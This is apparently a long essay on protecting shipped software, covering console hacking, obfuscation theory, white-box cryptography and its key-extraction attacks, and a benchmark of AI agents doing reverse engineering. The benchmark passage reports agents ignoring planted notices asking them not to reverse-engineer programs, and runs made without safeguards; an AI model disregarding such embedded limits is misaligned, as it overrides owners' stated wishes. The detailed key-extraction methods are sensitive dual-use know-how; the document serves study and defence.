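Sony also couldn't fully repair the consoles it had already sold, over 35 million according to bushing and colleagues. It had no way to update the earliest loaders. Its defence against reinstalling old, vulnerable software was weak because the console read its startup software from a memory chip twice, once to run it and once to verify it. Someone with extra hardware attached to the chip could supply an old version the first time and the current version the second.

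### A month with a protected program

The best study of how professionals attack protected software is *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, by Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues. It extends the earlier paper *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*. Three security companies each supplied an app, protected with the combination of defences its experts thought best. Professional testers tried to break the copy protection in a media player, forge a licence key, or generate valid one-time passwords without credentials. The apps ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of code before protection. Each team worked full-time for 30 days and wrote a report, which seven researchers coded sentence by sentence.

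The testers would not let anyone record them at work, and none of the reports showed how they divided their time between activities. We therefore can't determine from the study how many days each protection delayed the attackers, which is what a company buying protection would most like to know.

It does show that they looked for the easiest route and often bypassed protections instead of undoing them. They waited for a program to decrypt its own code and then copied the result. They replaced system functions with fakes that returned convenient values, or extracted one function from the program and ran it alone. Each method depends on watching or altering a running copy, as in the third premise.

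Some protections slowed the professionals down. Obfuscated libraries made it hard to study the code without running it, and one app kept debuggers out by attaching a debugger to itself first, since only one can attach at a time. But many of the obstacles were mundane, such as tools that didn't work properly on Android or ran into its limits on network access and file size. The professionals put a lot of effort into adapting tools and building new ones, partly because they wanted attacks that anyone could repeat.

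Ceccato and colleagues also put eight small programs online, each with a hidden 64-character key, and offered €200 to the first person to extract each key. One hobbyist broke five of the programs, getting past integrity checks by reading the correct values from an unmodified copy and feeding them to the altered one.

The three programs that survived all depended on a server, either for part of their code or to check the key. We would expect this if a large part of the owner's problem is no longer being able to see what the attacker does. But this is weak evidence, since it comes from one winner and a small prize. The hobbyist also mentioned trouble with a networking library, probably caused by their own device, so the server may have protected some programs by accident.

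### AI agents as reverse engineers

AI agents can now do much of this work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) used a test called SRE-Bench to measure how well they do it. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and compiled them into 262 versions, about half of them with extra protections. An agent received the compiled program without its source code and had to complete six tasks, such as writing a decoder for an unknown archive format or finding hidden behaviours in a game.

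The programs had to be new because models recognise old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed a lightly altered version of a public compression program in ten minutes for about $2. Reversing a new compressor of realistic size took it 95 minutes and cost $31.

| Model, as offered to the public | Versions fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
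| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 262 (3.8%) | $17.80 | 46 minutes |

The totals differ because the percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra has the fewest graded runs because it often refused the work on safety grounds. So an attacker with a private copy of a program may still depend on a hosted AI service that can refuse to study it.

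The protected programs used the result of a debugger check to calculate their decryption keys, so running one under a debugger produced a wrong key. An attacker can delete an ordinary check that makes a program quit when it finds a debugger, but these programs had no single check to delete. Compared with otherwise identical versions without them, this and the other protections cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, though each completed task cost about one and a half times as much.

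The designers also planted notices asking AI agents not to reverse-engineer the program. Capable agents ignored them, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

Without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of versions on a single attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Spence and colleagues caution that someone without their grader would have to work out which attempt was right. This is difficult for some tasks, such as removing malware without damaging anything else, but an attacker who wants to disable a licence check can run the altered program as many times as they like to see whether it starts.

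The test used only 19 programs, and their average size was about a twentieth of that of the largest app in Ceccato's study. *Reveree* (2026) also argues that a solve rate alone is too crude a measure of reverse-engineering agents. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests a further step, using real software. It gives agents a flawed program and its repaired version, both without source code, and asks them to trigger and exploit the flaw. Companies that ship software risk this kind of attack with every security update, because customers can compare the new copy with the old one. The owner of a hosted service can fix a flaw without giving anyone either version.

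### Was skill the real limit?

Millions of people owned a PlayStation 3 for about four years before anyone broke it this thoroughly, and the professionals in Ceccato's study had a month, a team and specialist tools. Such cases might suggest that having a copy was never worth much by itself, and that a shortage of people able and willing to attack shipped software protected it.

Michael Steil, who spoke briefly during the PlayStation talk, compared how long different devices had lasted. The Wii was hacked after one month and the Xbox 360 after twelve. He argued that the PlayStation 3 lasted longer because Sony originally let owners install Linux, so the people most able to break it had little reason to try. It lasted about twelve months after Sony closed the system. He admitted that this correlation doesn't prove the cause, but it fits the view that copies can stay safe for years if skilled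 people have little reason to attack them.

Still, those people needed a console to run their own code inside Sony's loaders. Only a few of them were needed, because one group's tool works for everyone. The objection hardly applies to a classifier whose weights the attacker holds, since calculating the gradient takes a few lines of standard code.

The shortage is also easing. We can't directly compare GPT-6 Astra's 18 minutes with a professional team's 30 days, because the programs and tasks were different. But if expensive labour was the main protection for shipped copies, they are losing it quickly. Cheaper labour also helps people who attack hosted services, but it doesn't lift the limits on their queries.

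## Can a shipped program reveal no more than its answers?

The fourth premise was that no rewriting of a program's code can remove the holder's advantages and keep the program useful. Software companies have long attempted such a rewriting by shuffling a program's logic until it is hard to follow. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher, because people keep breaking them. But their failure doesn't show that every method must fail. To find out, somebody has to define perfect obfuscation and then either build it or prove that nobody can.

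### What a perfect obfuscator would do

The standard definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2001. An obfuscator takes a program P and produces a new program O(P), which has to meet three conditions:

1. O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
2. The size and running time of O(P) are at most some fixed power of the original's, such as the square or the cube. This excludes the gigantic table that could replace AES.
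3. Whatever an attacker can compute efficiently from the code of O(P), someone could also compute efficiently by sending queries to P.

The last condition is the *virtual black-box* property. More exactly, for every efficient attacker A who reads the code, there must be an efficient simulator S who knows only the program's size and can query it, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

Here S^P means that S can query P, and ε shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the program's size. A and S each output a single bit, which we can think of as the answer to a yes-or-no question about P, such as whether its secret key starts with a 1.

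Barak and colleagues restricted the attacker's output to one bit because anyone who holds O(P) can output a complete working copy of the program, which someone with only queries usually can't do. A definition that counted this as a leak would be trivially impossible to meet. They chose the weakest reasonable version of the property so that proving it impossible would rule out the stronger versions too.

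### Running one program on another

The proof starts with two secret random strings, *a* and *b*, each 128 bits long, and three programs:

- C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and outputs zeros otherwise.
- D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that code on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 if it isn't.
- Z outputs zeros whatever its input.

Suppose an attacker holds obfuscated copies of C and D. They don't have to understand either one. They just run D with the code of C as its input. The obfuscated C still turns *a* into *b*, because obfuscation preserves behaviour, so D outputs 1. If the attacker had an obfuscated Z instead of C, D would output 0, except in the 1 in 2^128 case where *b* happens to be all zeros. A single run therefore tells the attacker whether they have C or Z. (D has to give up after a fixed number of steps, in case the code it receives never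 finishes. The second condition ensures that the obfuscated C finishes in time.)

Someone with only queries can't do this. C and Z give different answers only on the input *a*, and 10^18 queries have about a 3 in 10^21 chance of including it. Querying D doesn't help either. The attacker would want to submit C to it, but they can only query C and don't have its code. Any program they write themselves has only a 1 in 2^128 chance of turning *a* into *b*, since *b* is random.

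Someone who holds the code therefore always succeeds, while someone who can only query the programs almost never does, so no obfuscator can hide this pair of programs. The argument applies to every method of rewriting because it depends only on the rewritten programs still working.

### From two programs to one

The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues joined C and D into one program, F, with an extra input bit. F behaves like C when the bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. Someone who holds an obfuscated F can make two copies, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and run D on C as before. Someone who can only query F can learn no more than someone who can query C and D separately.

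This settled the question for programs that accept inputs of any length, but left open whether an obfuscator could work for *circuits*, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input wires. The trick fails for circuits because the copy of C that the attacker gets from the obfuscated F is as large as all of F, and the copy of D has too few input wires to take it in.

The solution is to pass C through D one gate at a time, in encrypted form. The new D contains an encryption key. It gives out the encrypted bits of *a*. It also takes two encrypted bits and an operation such as AND, and returns the encrypted result. If someone submits encrypted bits that decrypt to *b*, it outputs *a* unencrypted.

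The holder of the code works through C's gates in order, starting from the encrypted bits of *a* and asking D for the result of each gate. This gives them an encryption of *b*, C's output on *a*. They submit it, receive *a*, run C on *a* and see that the output isn't zeros. With Z in place of C, they would not receive *a*. Someone with only queries doesn't know C's gates, so they won't produce an encryption of *b* however often they ask D to combine encrypted bits.

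This version needs encryption that stays secure while D answers such questions, and Barak and colleagues build it from a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography assumes that such functions exist, but nobody has published a proof. Barak and colleagues avoid relying on this assumption by showing that an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. Suppose an obfuscator is given a program that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and 0 everywhere else. Obfuscating the program is easy, but recovering the bit from the result must be hard, because queries would almost never reveal it. The proof therefore rules out all obfuscators if one-way functions exist, and efficient ones even if they don't.

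Barak and colleagues also proved stronger versions, assuming one-way functions exist. For some programs, anyone who holds any working version can quickly recover the complete original source code, while someone who can only query the program can't work out even one chosen bit of it. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time doesn't help. They also designed a digital signature scheme that is secure by the usual standards, but anyone who holds a program that signs with the key can extract the key from it.

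### Programs that people can hide

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It contains a trap that works only when somebody runs the program on its own code, and developers have no reason to put one in a media player or an ordinary cipher. The theorem shows that no obfuscator gives virtual black-box security for every program, but it does not rule out hiding a particular program that people ship.

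Limiting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't avoid the problem. If some widely believed assumptions are true, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, there are counterexamples even among very shallow circuits. Goldwasser and Rothblum's *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* describes a later result by Goldwasser and Kalai that covers a large class of more natural programs. That result uses a stricter definition, in which the obfuscated program must reveal nothing extra even to an attacker who already has related information.

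Some programs are easy to obfuscate because queries already reveal everything about them. For example, one query is enough for a program that adds 7 to its input. A more useful case is a *point function*, such as a password check, which outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others.

Goldwasser and Rothblum describe how Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai obfuscate a point function, a program that accepts one password and rejects every other input. The program stores R(p), where R is a public function, instead of the password p itself. It accepts an input x if R(x) = R(p). If R behaves like a perfectly random function, the stored value is useless except for checking guesses. Websites do essentially the same thing when they store password hashes. Real hash functions aren't perfectly random, but Canetti and Wee found ways to obfuscate point functions under more precise assumptions about which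 problems are hard to solve. Hohenberger and colleagues obfuscated a more complicated program, which converts messages encrypted for one person into messages encrypted for another.

### As good as any other version

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out. *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Two such programs might calculate x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1).

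A simple method achieves this, but it is far too slow to use. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first that behaves like it. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore produce the same output, so no one can tell from the output which one was obfuscated.

Indistinguishability obfuscation does not obviously protect a secret. If every version of a film player exposes the key, the obfuscated version may expose it too. Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition with a clearer guarantee. Under *best-possible obfuscation*, anything an attacker can learn from the obfuscated program, they could also learn from any other program of the same size and behaviour. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that the two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

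One direction of the proof explains why iO is useful. Suppose a company obfuscates its player with iO, and another programmer writes an equivalent player of the same size that seems to hide the key better. An attacker who holds the second player can obfuscate it the same way. The result is indistinguishable from the company's obfuscated player, so the attacker can learn from it whatever they could have learned from the company's. The second player therefore hides nothing that the company's obfuscated player reveals. If any equivalent program of that size hides the key, the company's obfuscated player does too, even if the company doesn't know how to write that program.

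Under certain assumptions, a password check can be written as a program that reveals no more than its answers. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) states that a strong enough indistinguishability obfuscator, together with suitable one-way functions, can hide a point function, which is the kind of function a password check computes.

But even the best possible obfuscation may hide little. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider a restricted kind of program called an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and never goes back. Every such diagram has a unique smallest form that a computer can find quickly, and converting a diagram to that form is a best-possible obfuscation among diagrams. If the diagram checks a password, anyone can easily read the password from the smallest form, so the best-possible obfuscation hides nothing.

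### The cost and standing of iO in 2026

For years, every proposed construction of iO depended on new assumptions that its designers had introduced for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers already used for other things. Each is a claim that no efficient method can tell certain structured data from random data:

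| Assumption | Data that should look random |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Linear equations in secret numbers, with a small error in every equation |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Linear equations that are mostly exact, with a random error in a few |
| Simple pseudorandom generators | A long string made from a short random one, where each output bit depends on only a few input bits |
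| SXDH | The value g^(xy) to someone who knows g^x and g^y, in certain groups related by a special map |

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers with far more computing time than the usual definitions allow. In a 2021 talk with the same title, Lin reported a version that needs only three.

Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that a large quantum computer would break both versions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call whether quantum-resistant iO exists the main open question in the field. The current candidates use *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Branco and colleagues write that many of the new assumptions behind them are already known to be broken. Hsieh, Jain and Lin proposed another candidate in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum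 iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* after attacks revealed weaknesses in earlier ones. Vulnerability to quantum computers is a particular problem for shipped programs, because a holder can keep today's copy until such a computer is available.

Confidence in the four original assumptions comes largely from years of failed attempts to break them. That record is weaker evidence if AI can find attacks that people missed. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports rumours of unpublished results too dangerous to release. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that iO would be easy if P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The alphabetical search for an equivalent circuit would then be fast. But iO would be of little use, because attackers could also quickly find most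 secret keys from a program's answers.

Obfuscation is too slow for practical use at present. Buterin estimates that the running time of the constructions with the best security proofs grows faster than λ^10, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. With λ = 100, λ^10 is already 10^20 steps, and a fuller estimate puts one run at longer than the lifetime of the universe. His *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes Diamond iO, a design that needs less computation but is still infeasible and relies on less tested assumptions.

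PSE's *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from a research group working on practical iO, lists obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input as a goal. The photograph in the melanoma example has 150,528 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per number.

### Ten thousand guesses

Suppose somebody solves all these problems and sells a fast obfuscator with the full virtual black-box property for ordinary programs. A company uses it on a program that unlocks a document when the user enters the right four-digit PIN. The PIN and the document are perfectly hidden in the code.

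Anyone who holds the program can still try 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on. They need at most 10,000 runs, and 5,000 on average. At a thousandth of a second per run, they will have the document within ten seconds.

The obfuscator satisfies the definition, which compares the holder with someone who can send a great many queries, with no query budget and no owner watching. A web service that allowed 100 guesses would give the attacker a 1% chance, and its owner could notice the attempt. People who discuss obfuscation often overlook this difference, perhaps because "black box" is also the usual term for a hosted service.

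The company could add a counter that locks the program after three wrong guesses, but the holder can save a copy beforehand and restore it. Buterin mentions this as the one major exception to what obfuscation can do. An obfuscated program can't stop people from copying it, so it can't do anything that depends on everyone sharing one up-to-date record, such as keeping track of money.

Perfect obfuscation therefore removes only one of the five gains from holding a copy, the ability to learn from the internals. The holder can still run unlimited trials unobserved, on a copy that doesn't change, and can still alter to some extent what the program does. For example, an attacker can put a backdoor in an obfuscated traffic-sign recogniser by wrapping it in a small program that gives a false answer when a chosen pattern appears and passes every other picture to the original.

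Hiding a program's internals would sometimes barely hinder an attacker. An obfuscated image classifier wouldn't reveal its gradient, but Square Attack works well without it. Hiding the internals of a cipher with a 128-bit key would stop the attacker, because even with no limit on guesses, they couldn't try enough keys to find the right one.

### One-time programs need hardware

In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked what it would take to ship a program that limits how many times its holder can run it. A *one-time program* runs once, on an input the holder chooses, and reveals nothing about itself beyond that answer. A *k-time program* does the same for k inputs. Software alone can't achieve this, because the holder can copy the program and run the copy on another input.

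Their solution adds a very simple device, a *one-time memory*. It stores two keys and a marker bit that starts at 0. The first time the holder sends it a 0 or a 1, the device returns the corresponding key and sets the marker to 1. Once the marker is 1, the device returns only an error, so the holder never gets the other key.

The software part builds on a *garbled circuit*, in which each wire has two random keys, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Each gate becomes a small table of encrypted entries. One key from each input wire opens only the entry that contains the correct key for the output wire. The holder uses one device for each input bit to get the keys for their chosen input, and those keys unlock only the calculation for that input. Goldwasser and colleagues added protection against holders who deviate from the instructions.

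A four-digit PIN fits in 14 bits, so in the simplest version each guess would use up 14 devices, and a program that allowed three guesses would ship with 42. A thief would then have a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening the document. The hardware limits guesses as a server would, but the owner can't see the guesses or respond to them.

The devices are secure only if nobody can reset the marker and the key that the device doesn't return never leaks. Goldwasser and colleagues kept the device simple because hardware that does more calculation gives attackers more to measure. In a 2022 blog post, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the hardware in such proposals doesn't exist, and described work on using chips already in phones and cloud services instead.

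*Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* cites a proof that k-time programs, which can be run only k times, can't be made from software alone, even with quantum operations. Quantum physics does help with the different problem of protecting encrypted messages, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. "Unclonable encryption" uses this fact to prevent someone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. In July 2026 a graduate student and, separately, two professors released proofs that efficient unclonable encryption is possible without extra assumptions. Both papers credit the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, Hall (2026) reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

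### Claims about DRM and AI weights

Barak and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that protects every program. A film company needs to protect only one player, so the theorem doesn't prove that DRM can't work.

The computer scientists Tygar and Yee made a better argument against DRM, which is that distributing a program in encrypted form doesn't protect it, because the user's machine must have the decrypted program in memory to run it. Perfect obfuscation would overcome this objection where the secret is a key, since the code in memory would reveal nothing useful. It could even make a licence check impossible to remove, if the player decrypted films only when given a valid licence. But customers could still copy the player and share a licence that worked in it. They could also record the film, because the player has to output it.

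Better obfuscation would even help pirates in one respect. Sellers sometimes put a hidden mark in each customer's copy of a program to trace leaks. If the mark doesn't affect the program's behaviour, a pirate can hide it by running the program through an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. The result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy that never had a mark, so the seller can't reliably find the mark. Barak and colleagues used this argument to prove that such obfuscators can't coexist with even a very weak form of this marking. The seller might avoid the problem by making the program give an unusual answer to one secret input.

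The theorem is relevant to AI models because its counterexamples include shallow circuits of *threshold gates*, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, much like the units of an early neural network. If the assumptions about factoring and similar problems are right, no obfuscator can give virtual black-box protection to every network of this kind. But a classifier trained on photographs of skin has no trap in it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether somebody could hide its weights.

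Even if a perfect obfuscator hid its weights, a shipped model would be less safe than a hosted one, because the holder could question it in private for as long as they liked and perhaps train a copy on its answers.

The fourth premise is right about unlimited and unobserved trials, because people can copy files. Its claim about hidden internals is much less certain. No known method with a convincing security proof is fast enough to protect a program of useful size, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist for an ordinary cipher with a key inside.

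## Hiding a key inside shipped code

A *white-box implementation* is a cipher or signature program with its secret key built into the code in a form meant to resist extraction. Cryptographers haven't settled whether a program can hide a key, but software vendors already sell white-box implementations, mainly to streaming services and companies that make payment apps.

A streaming app may have to carry its decryption key, as an offline film player does. Ledger's *Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022) points out that a customer who extracted the key might be able to decrypt shows they hadn't paid for, and could give the key to people who don't have the app.

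Some payment apps use *host card emulation*, in which a phone imitates a contactless bank card in software, so the app holds credentials that a real card would keep inside its chip. The attacker is usually malware rather than the customer. Once malware has taken over the phone, it can see and change as much as the phone's owner can.

A secure chip would be a better place for the key. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) lists the reasons companies use software anyway. Some devices have no such chip, the chips are expensive to make and integrate, and they stay in use for so long that flaws are hard to deal with.

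### AES as a set of tables

Chow and colleagues published the first white-box version of AES in 2002. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles 16 bytes in ten rounds. In each round it combines every byte x with a key byte k using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then replaces the result with an entry from a public table called the S-box. Chow and colleagues merged the two steps into one table for each byte:

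T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

The program looks up x in a table of 256 entries, and k no longer appears as a separate value. An attacker can still recover k from the table. The S-box turns 0 into 99, and x ⊕ k is 0 only when x equals k, so the position of the entry 99 is the key byte.

Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the tables with random *encodings*, which are reversible substitutions of one value for another. In place of T the program contains

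T′ = O ∘ T ∘ I⁻¹

which removes the encoding I from the input, applies T, and adds the encoding O to the output. If the next table is R, the program contains R′ = P ∘ R ∘ O⁻¹. Running one after the other gives P ∘ R ∘ T ∘ I⁻¹, so O has cancelled. The attacker sees only the combined tables, never O by itself, and the values that pass through memory are all encoded. A single table reveals nothing about the key if O is completely random, because any key could have produced it. The first tables accept ordinary input and the last ones give ordinary output, so the whole program still computes AES.

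Completely random encodings of whole bytes make the tables too large. AES often XORs two bytes, and a table that does this for encoded bytes needs 65,536 entries. Chow and colleagues split each byte into two *nibbles* of four bits and encoded them separately, so each table needs only 256 entries. But a change in one nibble then has no effect on the encoded value of the other. To compensate, they also mixed the bits of whole bytes, and of groups of four bytes, with random linear transformations that cancel in the same way. The tables came to about 770,000 bytes, while an ordinary AES program needs a few thousand.

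### Taking a whole round at once

In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi broke the design by studying the tables of a round together. If an attacker joins these tables up, the encodings between them cancel, and only those at the edges of the round remain. Each output byte of the joined tables depends on four input bytes. Suppose the attacker holds three of these fixed and varies the fourth, x. The output is

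y = Q(g(x) ⊕ c)

where Q is the unknown output encoding, g contains the key byte, the S-box and the input encoding, and c depends on the three fixed bytes. Changing the fixed bytes changes c to some other value c′. The attacker can now compare the two outputs for each x, which shows how to get from one to the other:

y → Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ c ⊕ c′)

The complicated part, g, has disappeared. Different fixed bytes give 256 such maps, which together determine Q except for a simple transformation. The rest of the attack removes that transformation, and the attacker can then recover the key. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attack originally took about 2^30 steps and that later improvements reduced this to 2^22, about four million.

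Other researchers proposed repairs, but later attacks broke each one, including a 2009 design that lasted until 2012. These attacks all required the attacker to know what each table did, but vendors kept their designs secret and hid the tables with ordinary obfuscation. Someone with only the compiled program might need weeks of skilled work before they could begin the attack.

### Differential computation analysis

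Bos and colleagues removed most of that work in 2016 with *differential computation analysis*, or DCA. They adapted it from an attack on smart cards in which the attacker measures a chip's power consumption many times and looks for patterns. Someone who holds a program can record its memory accesses directly, without any measurement noise. As Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe it, the attack on AES goes as follows:

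1. Run the program on many random inputs and record the memory addresses or data it uses. Each run gives a *trace*, a long row of 0s and 1s.
2. Guess the first key byte, k. For each input byte p, calculate one bit of S(p ⊕ k), which AES has to compute in its first round.
3. Put the traces where this bit should be 0 in one group and those where it should be 1 in another.
4. Average each group at every point along the trace, and subtract one average from the other.
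5. Do this for all 256 possible values of k, and keep the one that gives the largest difference anywhere in the trace.

If the guess is right, the program handled different values in the two groups, so their averages differ at some point, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the program was doing there. If the guess is wrong, the groups are essentially random and their averages are similar everywhere. Guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2^128 for trying whole keys.

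The encodings ought to prevent this, because the predicted bit never appears in memory in its original form. But a nibble has only 16 possible values, too few for an encoding to hide the bit well. Eight of those values have a predicted bit of 0. Suppose that *a* of these eight have a 1 at some chosen position in their encoded form. An encoding only rearranges the 16 values, so exactly eight encoded nibbles have a 1 there, and 8 − a of them must belong to the other group. The difference between the averages is then

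|a/8 − (8 − a)/8| = |a − 4|/4

which can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A random encoding gives 0 about 38% of the time, and the attacker has several bits to try. Even 0 can give the key away, because wrong guesses seldom produce so flat a result. When Alpirez Bock and colleagues tested one AES program, the correct key byte often ranked last of the 256 if it didn't rank first. The linear transformations complicate this calculation, but they extended the attack to handle those too.

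In 2007, Brecht Wyseur published a challenge: a white-box program for DES, an older standard cipher. Nobody extracted its key for five years. With differential computation analysis (DCA), the whole job took less than an hour, including downloading the program, and needed 65 execution traces.

### Disturbing the calculation

*Differential fault analysis* is borrowed from attacks on chips. The attacker runs the program twice on the same input, changes one value in memory during the second run, and compares the outputs. Changing a value on a smart card takes special equipment, and a chip that detects the attack may destroy itself. With a program, the attacker only has to flip a bit in an emulator, and can restart the program if it crashes.

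Every AES round except the last has a step that blends four bytes together. The useful time for the attacker to change a byte is just before the last of these steps, because exactly four bytes of the output then change, in a recognisable pattern. The attacker can therefore flip bits at random and keep the runs that show the pattern, without first finding the right place in the code.

Suppose the change to the byte was δ. The blending turns it into changes of 2δ, δ, δ and 3δ in four bytes, by AES's own rules of multiplication. Each byte then passes through the S-box and the program XORs it with a byte K of the last round key. If O and O′ are the correct and faulty values of the first output byte, K must satisfy

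S⁻¹(O ⊕ K) ⊕ S⁻¹(O′ ⊕ K) = 2δ

and the other three bytes give similar equations with the same δ. The attacker doesn't know δ, but only some combinations of four key bytes fit any value of it. A few more faults eliminate all but one combination. Repeating this for the other bytes gives the last round key, from which anyone can calculate the original.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues used both attacks on four public programs:

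| Program | Cipher | Traces for DCA | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge | DES | 65 | 40 |
| Hack.lu 2009 | AES | 16 | 90 |
| SSTIC 2012 | DES | 16 | 60 |
| Karroumi's design | AES | about 500 | 80 |

The two programs that needed only 16 traces had no internal encodings.

Chips often defend against faults by doing the calculation twice and comparing the results. An attacker who holds the program can copy the faulty result over the correct one so that the comparison succeeds. In *Haystack Ciphers*, Charlès and Udovenko (2025) tried protections from the hardware literature in the white-box setting and found new fault attacks, so designers still need better defences.

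### Four public contests

Vendors' secret designs might be much better than published ones. The organisers of the WhibOx contest started it partly because companies were relying on home-made designs that no outsider could assess. Entrants submit the source code of a program containing a key they chose, and anyone can download it and try to extract the key. Both sides may stay anonymous and keep their methods secret. An entry's score rises with the square of the time before its key is extracted.

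Entrants in a 2017 contest had to hide an AES key in a program of at most 20 megabytes that ran within a second. *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers broke all 94 entries, 86% of them in less than a day.

The 86% makes white-box protection look worse than it was, because many entries had none. Alpírez Bock and Treff, in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, retested all the entries and found that 37 were plain AES. Thirteen entries lasted at least a day, which is 14% of the total but 23% of the 57 with some protection. Fully automated DCA broke 50 entries, including the plain ones, and fully automated fault analysis broke another 14.

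The winning entry, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, lasted 28 days. It ran 4,096 AES calculations side by side, only three of which used the real key. The calculations were written as a network of logic gates, hidden behind about 1,200 functions with meaningless names and an interpreter for an invented instruction set. Goubin, Paillier and colleagues isolated one real calculation of about 600,000 gates and removed more than half of them as redundant. They then graphed which values depended on which and used clusters in the graph to locate the S-boxes.

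To get the key from a cluster, the attackers assumed that each bit of the S-box's output was the XOR of some of the cluster's values. Each run of the program then gives one linear equation. With enough runs, the equations have a solution if the key guess is right and almost certainly have none if it is wrong.

This method also defeats *masking*, a common defence against DCA. A masked program splits each secret bit into several random-looking shares whose XOR is the bit, and all but one of the shares together reveal nothing. Goubin, Rivain and Wang compare two ways to find five shares among 1,000 recorded values. Trying every set of five means testing about 2^43 combinations, while solving linear equations takes about 2^28 steps for each key guess. Designers responded with a nonlinear mask, which represents a bit as ab ⊕ c. Linear equations can't undo this, but c equals the hidden bit three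 times out of four because ab is usually 0, and DCA can detect that correlation.

Some designers then combined both types of mask. The 2019 contest, again on AES, attracted 27 entries, and three were still unbroken at the deadline, after 51, 50 and 30 days in public. Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke all three by 2020. They used the fact that to multiply two masked values, a program has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other. An attacker who lists everything the program multiplies by a particular share gets a full set of the other value's shares, and can add them up to recover that value.

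### Signatures fell faster

For 2021 the organisers switched to ECDSA, the signature method that Sony had misused. A signer needs a new random number k for every signature, but someone who holds the program can switch off its source of randomness, so entrants had to calculate k from the message. Two signatures made with the same k expose the key, as happened to Sony. In *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) could find two messages with the same k for 60% of the entries.

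Calculating k from the message also helps fault analysis, because signing the same message twice uses the same k. Suppose the correct signature is r and s. The attacker disturbs the calculation of r and gets r′ and s′ instead. With z for the hash of the message and d for the private key, as before,

k/d = (r − r′) / (s − s′) mod n

d = z / ((k/d) s − r) mod n

In the earlier example, n was 23, z was 4, and the signature was r = 3 and s = 5. If a fault changes r to 4, the program outputs s′ = 11. Modulo 23, k/d is then −1 / −6 = 4, and the private key d is 4 / (4 × 5 − 3) = 4 / 17 = 7.

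The fault can happen almost anywhere in the calculation of r, which is most of the program's work. Ledger's tool altered random parts of each program without anyone looking at the code and extracted the keys of 84 of the 97 entries within minutes. Bauer, Drexler and colleagues deleted individual instructions and broke 88 with this same type of fault (*Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, 2022).

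Barbu and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 entries weak because these entries handled k or the private key in plain form. No entry, including the strong ones, survived longer than 35 hours.

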